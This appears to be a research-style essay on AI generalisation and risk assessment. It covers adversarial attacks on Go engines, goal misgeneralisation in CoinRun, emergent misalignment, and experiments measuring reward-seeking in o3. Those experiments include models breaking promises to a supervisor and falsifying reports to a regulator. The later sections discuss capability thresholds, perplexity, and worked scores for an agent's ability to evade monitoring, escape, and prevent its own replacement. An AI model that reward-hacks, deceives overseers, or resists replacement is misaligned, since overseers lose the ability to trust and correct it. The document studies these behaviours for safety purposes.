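The Go experiments show that a system can be far better than any human on average and still lose to a simple strategy nearly every time, so high average skill does not guarantee reliability. They also show that this weakness can persist when the system is given more search, more examples or a different network.

Such failures should have been easy to avoid in Go, because an attacker can only place a stone or pass, the rules never change, and every engine trains against an opponent that is trying to win. Language models accept any text, and an agent may also read web pages and files written by strangers. Tseng and colleagues infer that reliability will be harder to achieve in open-ended settings, which is reasonable but based on one game. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go engines might be unusually vulnerable, and most of the engines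 in question share a training method. Training against a varied population of opponents, as some programs for other games do, might leave fewer weaknesses.

General-purpose models also have resources that KataGo lacks. They learn from the writing of many people rather than from games against themselves, so training is more likely to expose their blind spots. People can warn a language model in one sentence about a trick, and it may then recognise the trick in the same conversation, whereas Wu had to generate thousands of games. The model can also write a program to check its answer. None of this proves that a model would recognise the next variation, and no experiment on a Go engine could show whether it would.

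A game of Go has a clear winner, so researchers can measure a win rate over 1,000 games. A model's legal advice or research proposal is harder to score, and nobody may notice if the advice is bad. General models could therefore have unrecorded gaps as severe as KataGo's, or they could have fewer gaps than the Go results suggest. A shortage of reported failures would not show which is true.

The adversary also had favourable conditions, because KataGo's network stayed the same while it practised and nothing limited the number of games. A company that hosts its own model can notice someone trying thousands of variations and change the model in the meantime, a kind of defence that Tseng and colleagues suggest for Go. Open models and open biological tools lack this protection.

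Finally, Go engines show only one of the kinds of failure that matter for loss of control. KataGo lost because it chose bad moves while still playing to win, so its defeats are not evidence about systems that stay competent in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal.

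## Do goals carry over along with skill?

An AI system can fail in an unfamiliar situation because it lacks the skill to handle it, as KataGo did when rings of stones appeared on the board. It can also remain skilled but pursue a goal its developers did not want, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. A delivery robot with the first problem might get stuck at an unfamiliar gate, while one with the second might open the gate and leave the parcel at the wrong house.

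Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) argue in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that competently pursuing the wrong goal may be more dangerous than incompetence. Incompetence can cause accidents, but a competent system with the wrong goal can use all its abilities to bring about something terrible.

The danger grows with generality, because a more general system stays competent in more situations. Suppose a system meets 1,000 unfamiliar situations, and in one in 20 its goal differs from the intended one. If it stays competent in a tenth of the situations, it fails through incompetence 900 times and competently pursues the wrong goal about five times. If it stays competent in nine-tenths of them, it fails through incompetence 100 times and competently pursues the wrong goal about 45 times. Total failures fall from 905 to 145, so the system looks much safer, even though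 the more dangerous failure is nine times as common. A more general system also has more ways to pursue a wrong goal, as the purchasing AI could with its email account.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. The character starts at the left of each level and has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The program that controls the character earns 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. Langosco and colleagues trained a program on computer-generated levels with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places. The program still dodged the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

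A success rate alone could have hidden this. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a program that had trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin 59.13 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than a baseline program, which collected it 55.50 per cent of the time. A coin often lies on the way to the end, so a character can pick it up in passing. The trained program may have collected more coins only because it was less likely to fall into lava or get stuck.

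The program could not have learned from the training levels whether its developers wanted it to seek the coin or the end of the level.

| Position of the coin | Coin-seeker's points | End-seeker's points |
|---|---|---|
| At the end (every training level) | 10 | 10 |
| Somewhere else (test levels) | 10 | 0, unless the coin is in its path |

Reinforcement learning adjusts a program according to the reward it earns. If two goals earn the same reward on every training level, more practice on those levels doesn't favour either one. The outcome then depends on which goal the program learns more easily. Running to the right is simple and doesn't require the program to recognise a coin. Langosco and colleagues compare this with human evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced people who mostly care about things like food and love.

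Jebari and Lundborg argued that a specialised system's desires stay within its task. Even if they are right, training may give the system the wrong desire from the start.

In another experiment, the program had to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem instead, and the program went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. Its training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered. Brown and Young (2026) studied the problem on a larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using more than 100 training sequences and more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that the most salient features drive how goals generalise, which suggests that the results may be partly predictable.

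A third game rewarded the program only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the program routinely gathered every key before opening the remaining chests, even though the extra keys were useless. It had learned to treat collecting keys as an end rather than a means of opening chests. A more capable agent could learn to value money or computing power in the same way.

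Strange behaviour does not always mean that a system has a goal, so Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test. Let τ (tau) stand for what the system did in the new situation. The probability of that behaviour, if the system is pursuing some goal, is

**p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R)**, summed over every candidate goal R.

Here η(R) (eta) is how plausible goal R was beforehand, and p(τ | R) is how probable the behaviour would be if the system were pursuing R. A similar sum over programs without goals gives p_device(τ). If the system earns little reward but p_agent is on average larger than p_device, it counts as pursuing a wrong goal. A character that jumps over three monsters on its way past the coin easily meets this definition. The result depends on which goals the researchers include and how plausible they consider each one. They calculated the sums for a small grid world, but this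 would be much harder for a complicated system.

Placing coins randomly in only 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the CoinRun program's goal generalisation. This effect is surprisingly strong because the program had little incentive to look for coins. If it had simply headed for the end of each level and picked up about 55 per cent of misplaced coins by accident, it would have missed about nine coins in 1,000 levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level were enough to teach the program to find them everywhere. A similar remedy worked less well in a maze where the program had to find some cheese. The cheese's position had to vary over quite a large region before the program stopped relying on its usual location. The remedy also requires developers to know which two goals they need to tell apart, and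 a realistic task may have hundreds of candidates.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers often adapt a language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on a narrow task could change a model's behaviour broadly, in ways its developers would not want. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. For instance, a version of the open model Qwen 2.5 fine-tuned on risky financial advice also recommended extreme risks in answers unrelated to finance.

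The problem has much the same structure as in CoinRun. Examples of reckless financial advice fit the rule "be reckless about money" and the broader rule "be reckless" equally well, so the result depends on which rule the model learns more easily.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to try to get a model to learn only the narrow rule. They looked for a model that had learned the training examples just as well but behaved better elsewhere, and did not find a strong case. This is some evidence that the broad change is easier to learn than the narrow rule, though another method might still separate the two.

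The misbehaviour is broad but uneven, so a fine-tuned model may answer one question unrelated to the fine-tuning badly and another well. The original model seems to account for part of this unevenness. Before any fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues recorded the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text, for each test question. These activations could be used to predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be after fine-tuning. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the activations in similar directions for the training examples and the test questions. A single internal change may therefore affect both, although this overlap doesn't prove it.

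Something similar happens when a model learns to cheat. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which training on open reward hacking, such as rigging the tests that check a program, made models behave worse on unrelated prompts. One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that they want the behaviour the reward encourages, so that it does not learn to go against their wishes. This helps only partly and can have unwanted side effects.

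A narrow change to a general model can affect how it behaves in unrelated tasks. Training AlphaGo to play a bad opening would only make it worse at Go, but a language model uses much of the same network to give financial advice, write code and answer a worried parent. Drexler was encouraged by how easily a developer could turn a general model into a specialised service. But a company that does this should check how the model behaves outside that service, especially if users can ask it about other things.

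### Learning what the grader wants

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, an automatic grader usually scores its answers. The model may learn to do what the developers intended, or it may learn to work out what the grader will reward and do that. Højmark and colleagues call the second tendency reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, the two kinds of model act alike, much like the coin-seeker and the end-seeker in training.

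The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. "Belief" here means only information the model has absorbed that can affect what it does. The method has three steps.

1. They generated thousands of documents, including fake news articles, memos and blog posts, in which the grader prefers one thing and the developer's leadership prefers the opposite. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on these documents.
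2. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents in which the two preferences were the other way round.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behaviour.

If f is the behaviour in question, the measure is

**gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers it) − (rate of f when the grader opposes it)**,

with the leadership taking the opposite side each time. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

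The documents described what people and graders preferred but never how an AI behaved, so the model had no behaviour to copy. Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been simpler, but models tend to recognise such a prompt as a test. The opposing preferences were necessary because, in early trials, a model told about only one party's preference often inferred that everyone else shared it.

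The researchers tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Most of the experiments used trivial choices, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, though the increase was clear on some tests and small or uncertain on others. When two of the other parties disagreed, the models' preference for one over the other changed comparatively little between versions. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents.

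In a further experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then received a coding task that tempted it to use the tool. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 |

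The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it read any of the documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. It largely stopped when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Its honesty depended heavily on what it thought would score well, which is worrying. The gap was also much larger for the late version than for the early one in a second test, which put pressure on the model to falsify reports to a regulator.

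These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results show a change during one real training run, but not how the released model behaves. The method did well in trials on models that the researchers had trained to please a known party, though it had trouble with one trained to please users. It also identified models that other researchers had trained to cheat. The average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points in one of these, compared with 33 in the unmodified model, and 15 points in another, compared with 2.

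Varying the training corrected the CoinRun program's goal, but it may not correct reward-seeking. A developer can easily build a level in which running right earns no reward, but not one in which pursuing the reward earns none. A reward-seeker that understands the grader will score as well as a model that does what the developers intended wherever the grader is right, and higher wherever the grader is wrong.

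### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

More variety could even make the problem worse. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that describes the training pressures that make some of a model's traits more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies, such as seeking reward, that work across many environments (kinds of task, each with its own way of scoring).

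*Physics of RL*, an essay with an earlier and much simpler model, shows how this could happen. In each environment, a model's average reward is

**average reward = p × s + (1 − p) × l**

where p is the share of attempts in which the model reasons about the reward, s is its average reward on those attempts, and l is its average reward on the rest. On the remaining attempts it relies on local skill, meaning habits that suit that particular environment.

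The argument then runs as follows.

1. Training reinforces whatever earns more, so p tends to rise where s is greater than l.
2. Both s and l improve with practice, and each gets practice in proportion to how often the model uses it.
3. Local habits carry over poorly from one environment to another. If the total amount of training is fixed, adding environments leaves less practice for each habit.
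4. Working out what a grader wants is useful everywhere. Practice in one environment therefore improves it in the others, and adding environments costs it little.
5. Once reward-seeking earns more than the local habits, the model uses it more often, which gives it still more practice.

Some invented figures illustrate how much difference variety can make. Suppose a model makes 100,000 attempts in total and initially reasons about the reward in 1 in 100 of them. Suppose also that lessons about graders carry over perfectly and local habits don't carry over at all.

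| Environments | Practice for each local habit | Practice for reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 9,900 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 99 | 1,000 |

With one environment, the local habit gets 99 times as much practice as reward-seeking. With 1,000 environments, reward-seeking gets about ten times as much practice as any local habit, even though the model at first uses it no more often than it would with one environment. In the essay's simulations, models that started with a weaker tendency to seek reward needed more environments before reward-seeking became dominant. This relationship was close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes.

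The result depends on several assumptions, some of which the essay describes as unrealistic. Reasoning about the reward must give an advantage, either from the start or because the model gets better at it faster. It must also carry over between environments at least as well as the local skills do. The essay treats every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, though a real model may do some of each. It also assumes that getting better at the task doesn't help a model that is reasoning about reward. This is hard to accept, because a programmer trying to please an examiner still has to know how to program. The essay suggests that dropping this last assumption would make reward-seeking even more likely to win.

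A commenter on the essay objected that if a model needs the local skill anyway, reward-seeking may not be worth the extra effort of thinking about the grader. Another thought that motives tied to a particular task might help a model think of the best strategies more readily. The first commenter also pointed out that arithmetic carries over to many environments without being a form of reward-seeking. This limits what we can conclude from the prediction, because if varied training favours general strategies, it should also favour careful planning and checking one's work.

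The o3 results fit the prediction but do not test it, because they compare earlier and later stages of a single run. A proper test would be to train copies of one model for the same length of time, some on a few kinds of task and others on many, and then measure the gap in each copy.

Even if reward-seeking becomes common, it need not lead to a secret long-term plan. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that a model with such a plan has to keep reasoning that high scores serve its real aim. If this reasoning never affects the model's behaviour in training, it might disappear, leaving a model that just wants to score well. That would be less frightening, although nobody could rely on such a model when its work wasn't scored.

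Developers who want a general agent can hardly avoid varied training, because it teaches a model to cope with unfamiliar tasks. It corrected the program that ignored the coin. But if the prediction is right, varied training may also encourage a motive that is much harder to detect.

### Whether good behaviour carries over

Doing what the user wants also works across many environments. Where graders are accurate, it gets as much reward as reward-seeking does, and it could benefit from variety for the same reasons. Which strategy the model ends up with may depend on where it starts. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares the process to updating a belief on new evidence, where the prior likelihood of each pattern affects the result. A model already disposed to be helpful before reinforcement learning might therefore stay that way. Its developers would still have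 to keep grader errors rare, since each error favours reward-seeking.

Recent evidence suggests that good behaviour can spread beyond the fields in which it is trained. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to encourage traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction, using realistic scenarios from fields including health, science and education. They tested the models on more than 50 benchmarks. On over 80 per cent of these, the models did better than others that had used the same amount of computing power on different training. The improvement extended to fields that the training had not covered, and it lasted when people deliberately tried to make the models misbehave.

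OpenAI did not publish the details of its training data, so Samyani and Jozdien built their own for *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026), which reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI. A brief training run of 100 steps, with 512 attempts each, improved the model's behaviour in fields it had not trained on and made it more resistant to prompts that told it to play a harmful character. The results on two newer models were much weaker. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their artificial data was not good enough to teach those models much, and that the models had less room to improve. Both explanations are plausible, but for now the effect is well supported on only a few models.

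Emergent misalignment makes the finding more credible. If training on a few reckless answers can make a model reckless in general, training on honest answers might well make it honest in general, since in both cases the model learns something broader than its examples. This would avoid the main difficulty with training on varied coins, which is that developers have to anticipate every situation in which a model might do wrong.

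However, good scores don't prove that a model has good goals. A reward-seeker would also do well on an honesty benchmark if it could tell that the benchmark rewarded honesty. Resistance to hostile prompts is better evidence, because a superficial habit should give way more easily, but a model might recognise those prompts as tests too. Højmark and colleagues' method offers a stricter check. Researchers could train a model to behave well, fine-tune it on documents in which the grader rewards deception, and see whether it still keeps its promises.

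## What a risk assessment should measure

People deciding whether to release a model rely mostly on measures of its capabilities, because tests of its goals are still new. The European Union and OpenAI have each favoured a single figure for general capability. AI companies also keep lists of dangerous skills, with a threshold for each. Some researchers propose recording a whole capability profile and grading generality and autonomy separately.

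### Training compute in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act distinguishes narrow from general AI. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), it regulates AI systems based on the risks they pose, but it regulates general-purpose models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, based on their capabilities. The strictest rules for these models apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly those as capable as the most advanced models. Their developers must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

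Capability is hard to measure in a way that would stand up in court, so the EU AI Act uses training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, as a substitute. Under the text published in July 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

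A common rule of thumb estimates that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the network) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. A model half the size trained on the same text would be under it.

EU lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028, but the Commission can already enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

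Compute is useful largely because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it measures what goes into training, not how capable the resulting model is. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish revealed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train (*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal, 2026). Many of these models may still exceed the EU's threshold, but a threshold ten times higher would have missed them. As training methods improve, developers can train increasingly capable models without reaching a fixed threshold.

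It also leaves out narrow systems. A tool that only designs proteins is not a general-purpose model, however much compute its training used. An American executive order of October 2023, which the next administration revoked, dealt with this by setting a separate limit for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The limit was 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the limit for other models.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

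In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a measure of what training achieves (*Perplexity and Intelligence*; Pachocki, 2026). He argued that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

A language model gives every possible next word a probability. Perplexity measures how well those probabilities fit a text the model has not seen. If the model gave the n words that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

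**perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)**

Suppose a text has four words, to which the model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/16. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model did as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A model that gave every word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect model would have a perplexity of 1.

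Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call pretraining loss. In pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning, a model learns to predict text. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures Pachocki released. The last two columns below follow from those figures if the logarithms are natural, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token, % |
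|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40 |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47 |

The scores of GPT-4 and a model that produced important new mathematics differ by only seven percentage points. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's observation that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. This makes it hard to set a limit in advance.

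Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They described perplexity as their "closest approximation of model IQ". But Constantin points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they did not suggest where the first limit should be or who would check that companies kept to it.

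Perplexity reflects improvements in training methods that a measure of training compute would miss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that log-perplexity in OpenAI's data fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. An assessor who saw that change would have good reason to test new models more often.

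Comparing models from different companies is harder. OpenAI measured its models on its own computer code, and Anthropic uses other data. Models also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose a second model splits the four words in the example into eight tokens and gives the whole text the same probability, 1/256. Its perplexity is the eighth root of 256, which is 2, so it looks much better even though it predicted the text equally well.

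Perplexity can also favour the less accurate of two models, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows. Suppose one model always gives the right word a 40 per cent chance and a single wrong word 60 per cent. Its best guess is wrong every time, but its perplexity is 2.5. A second model gives the right word a 90 per cent chance nine times out of ten and a one in 100,000 chance the tenth time. Its best guess is right nine times out of ten, but that one confident mistake raises its perplexity to about 3.5, which is a worse score.

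### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan, 2026). The most important is that loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems, write code and act as assistants. Kaplan compared OpenAI's loss figures with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

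| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss tends to indicate the least it can do, but not the most. An assessor can therefore treat a low loss as a reason to test a model thoroughly, but a high loss doesn't justify skipping the tests.

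凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the other two drawbacks. A company could evade the limit at almost no cost by adjusting its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to make models depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and some evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. If varied training favours reward-seeking, as van der Weij and colleagues predict, the limit could encourage training that makes a model hard to trust.

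Perplexity is also a weak measure of risk because it is an average over a great deal of text. Suppose one token in a million concerns the engineering of viruses, and a new model halves its perplexity on those tokens while staying the same on all others. Its overall log-perplexity falls by only 0.0000007, which is too small to notice.

Kaplan would track three things besides loss: overall capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The capability score, like loss, is a single number. The other two are more useful for assessing the risk of losing control of AI, because they concern particular things a model might do.

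### A threshold for each dangerous skill

Large AI companies publish safety frameworks that commit them to certain precautions once a model reaches a given level of a dangerous skill. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets a High and a Critical threshold for each. In biology, a model counts as High if it could meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training make a known threat. It counts as Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model and while it is developing a Critical one.

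This framework is a better guide to misuse than perplexity is, because it starts from a harm and a kind of user, and assessors don't have to settle whether the model is generally intelligent. But it would miss several things.

OpenAI's framework sets no threshold for persuasion. An earlier version tracked it, but OpenAI now handles it through rules on use, although the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues have since found AI models more persuasive than elite debaters. The framework also lists long-range autonomy, the ability to copy itself and survive, and the ability to undermine safeguards as research subjects, also without thresholds. These abilities are much of what an AI would need to escape. The framework covers only OpenAI's models, so it does not apply to a university that publishes a biological design tool.

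Separate thresholds can also miss dangerous combinations. In an invented example, a harmful project needs four skills, and a company sets a threshold of 50 per cent success for each. One model scores 55 per cent on the first skill and 5 per cent on each of the others. It crosses one threshold, but its chance of succeeding at all four is about 0.007 per cent. Another model scores 45 per cent on every skill and crosses no threshold, yet its chance is about 4 per cent, roughly 600 times as high.

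### Grading generality and autonomy separately

An assessor who keeps the full profile can see such combinations. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grades for generality and autonomy would add to the skill scores but not replace them, because two equally general systems may differ greatly in what they can do with a virus.

Aguirre proposes regulation based on a similar division. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence would be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for any harm even if they had taken reasonable care. More limited systems would qualify for safe harbours from that liability. The most capable and dangerous systems would also need extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone built or released them, while specialised systems would face lighter oversight in proportion to their risk.

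The liability rule is attractive because it gives companies a financial reason to leave out properties they don't need. A firm that sells legal research could avoid strict liability by making sure its product cannot act on its own. But tiers that depend only on how many properties are strong would put a chess engine in the same tier as a virus-design tool, so Aguirre also wants stricter rules for virus-design tools. The proposal also includes hard caps on compute, which have the same weakness as the EU threshold.

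Autonomy needs particular care because users can easily turn a chatbot into an agent. An assessment should grade a model by the highest level of autonomy a user could easily give it, rather than the level at which the company sells it. For an open model, this includes any autonomy that outsiders could add.

Assessors should also test how well an agent uses other software, since a tool can supply a skill the agent lacks. Lassiter and Bent describe one measure, the Tool Dexterity Index. At each chance to use a tool, the agent scores 1 for the best use, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool, and the index is the average score. An agent that made the best use of a tool seven times out of ten, misused a tool once and ignored a better one twice would score (7 − 1 − 1)/10 = 0.5.

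### Strongest and weakest skills in a worked example

Which entry in a profile matters depends on the harm. A thief might empty a bank account either by deceiving its owner or by breaking into the bank's computers. Either skill is enough, so the strongest relevant score matters. Making a biological weapon takes several skills together, so the weakest score matters, unless a person or a tool fills the gap. If sᵢ is the system's score on skill i and hᵢ is the helper's, then

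**joint score = the lowest, over all the skills needed, of max(sᵢ, hᵢ)**

The following figures are hypothetical. Causing the harm requires three skills, which an assessor has scored from 0 to 100. The expert is an experienced laboratory scientist who knows little about design.

| Skill | Go engine | Biological design tool | General-purpose agent | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 0 | 90 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
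| Organising the project | 0 | 0 | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Laboratory knowledge | 0 | 0 | 60 | 10 | 85 |

Neither the novice nor the expert can get above 10 alone. The joint scores with each system are as follows.

| User | No AI | Go engine | Design tool | Agent | Agent running the design tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Expert | 10 | 10 | 80 | 50 | 80 |

For misuse, the useful figure is the rise above the "No AI" column. The Go engine adds nothing. The design tool adds 70 points for the expert and none for the novice, while the agent adds 40 for both. The design tool would therefore look more dangerous than the agent in tests with only experts, and less dangerous in tests with only novices. The last column assumes that the agent can run the tool properly, which an assessor could check with a measure like the Tool Dexterity Index.

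Taking the minimum score is a rough rule. It implies that the novice gains nothing from the design tool, although doing one step better always helps a little. If every step has to succeed at the first attempt, multiplying the scores is more accurate, and it ranks the systems in much the same order.

Accidents call for a different calculation. A system's best skills matter less than how it performs in the worst situations its job will bring, and whether anyone checks the result:

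**errors that get through = decisions × error rate × share of errors nobody catches**

The assessment should then consider how much damage each error does. An error caused by KataGo's blind spot only loses a game of Go. A biological design tool might be wrong half the time, but scientists test its designs in the laboratory before using them, so most errors only waste time. An agent's autonomy also directly affects the risk of accidents. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day with an error rate of 1 per cent makes ten errors a day. If a person reviews its work and catches nine in ten, one gets through, and if nobody reviews it, all ten do.

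Greater skill can increase the number of accidents. Suppose an AI agent's error rate falls to 0.1 per cent, and its owners are so impressed that they stop checking its work and give it 50,000 decisions a day. It then makes 50 unchecked errors a day. The assessor has to consider both how good the system is and what people will trust it with.

For loss of control, the relevant skills are the three the purchasing AI needed to prevent its replacement. The Go engine and the design tool score 0 on all of them. Suppose the agent scores 70 for modelling its own situation, 80 for using means outside its task and 40 for adapting when people respond. Its average is 63, but its joint score is 40. The joint score could rise to 65 if the agent found a person better at dealing with suspicious engineers, and the agent's owners could bring the score close to zero by cutting off its access to other computers.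 Even a high score would show only that the agent could escape, so the assessor also needs to test what it is inclined to do, using a test such as the one devised by Højmark and colleagues.

Nobody has a complete list of the skills an AI would need to escape, so a separate grade for generality is a useful warning sign when assessing that risk. The grade adds less to an assessment of misuse when the harm is specific and the skills required to cause it are well understood.

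The simpler measures would treat these three systems quite differently. The EU's threshold could apply to the agent but not to the design tool. Perplexity on OpenAI's code has no meaning for a Go engine or a program that designs proteins. A skill threshold would cover the design tool if its developer had adopted a framework, but developers of such tools often haven't. A rough profile that included all three would be more useful than a precise figure for one.

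### Limits of a capability profile

A profile covers only the skills somebody has tested, and readers can easily mistake an empty entry for a zero. Tests also become less useful as models approach the highest achievable score. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that scores on MMLU, a once-popular multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose from 32.4 per cent for GPT-2 to 86.4 for GPT-4 and 90.2 for GPT-4.1. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93. An assessor who kept using MMLU would wrongly conclude that models had almost stopped improving.

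Tests may also underestimate what a model can do, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 until OpenAI changed the model's memory settings. A criminal with months might find better instructions or tools for a model than an evaluator with two weeks. A model that recognises a test might also deliberately underperform.

A model that fails every trial in a short series may still be able to do the task. If it fails a dangerous task 100 times in a row, its true success rate could still be 3 per cent, since a model with that rate would fail all 100 trials about one time in 20. At that rate, 1,000 trials would produce about 30 successes. A low score should therefore be reported with the number of attempts and how hard the testers tried. If a mistake would be very harmful, the assessor should use the highest score consistent with the evidence.

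Finally, profiles go out of date, sometimes because of models the public hasn't seen. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report, describes three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, that appear in Kaplan's charts. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the best model the company had released. People who read an assessment of Fable 5.2 would learn little about the models Anthropic's own staff could already use.

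So an assessor should test a model before its developer starts using it internally, and again after any further training or new access to tools. Faisal reports two proposals that would help. Kaplan wants independent auditors to work inside the companies and check measurements on models that outsiders cannot access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that companies wait a set number of days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research, which would give the auditors time to test it.
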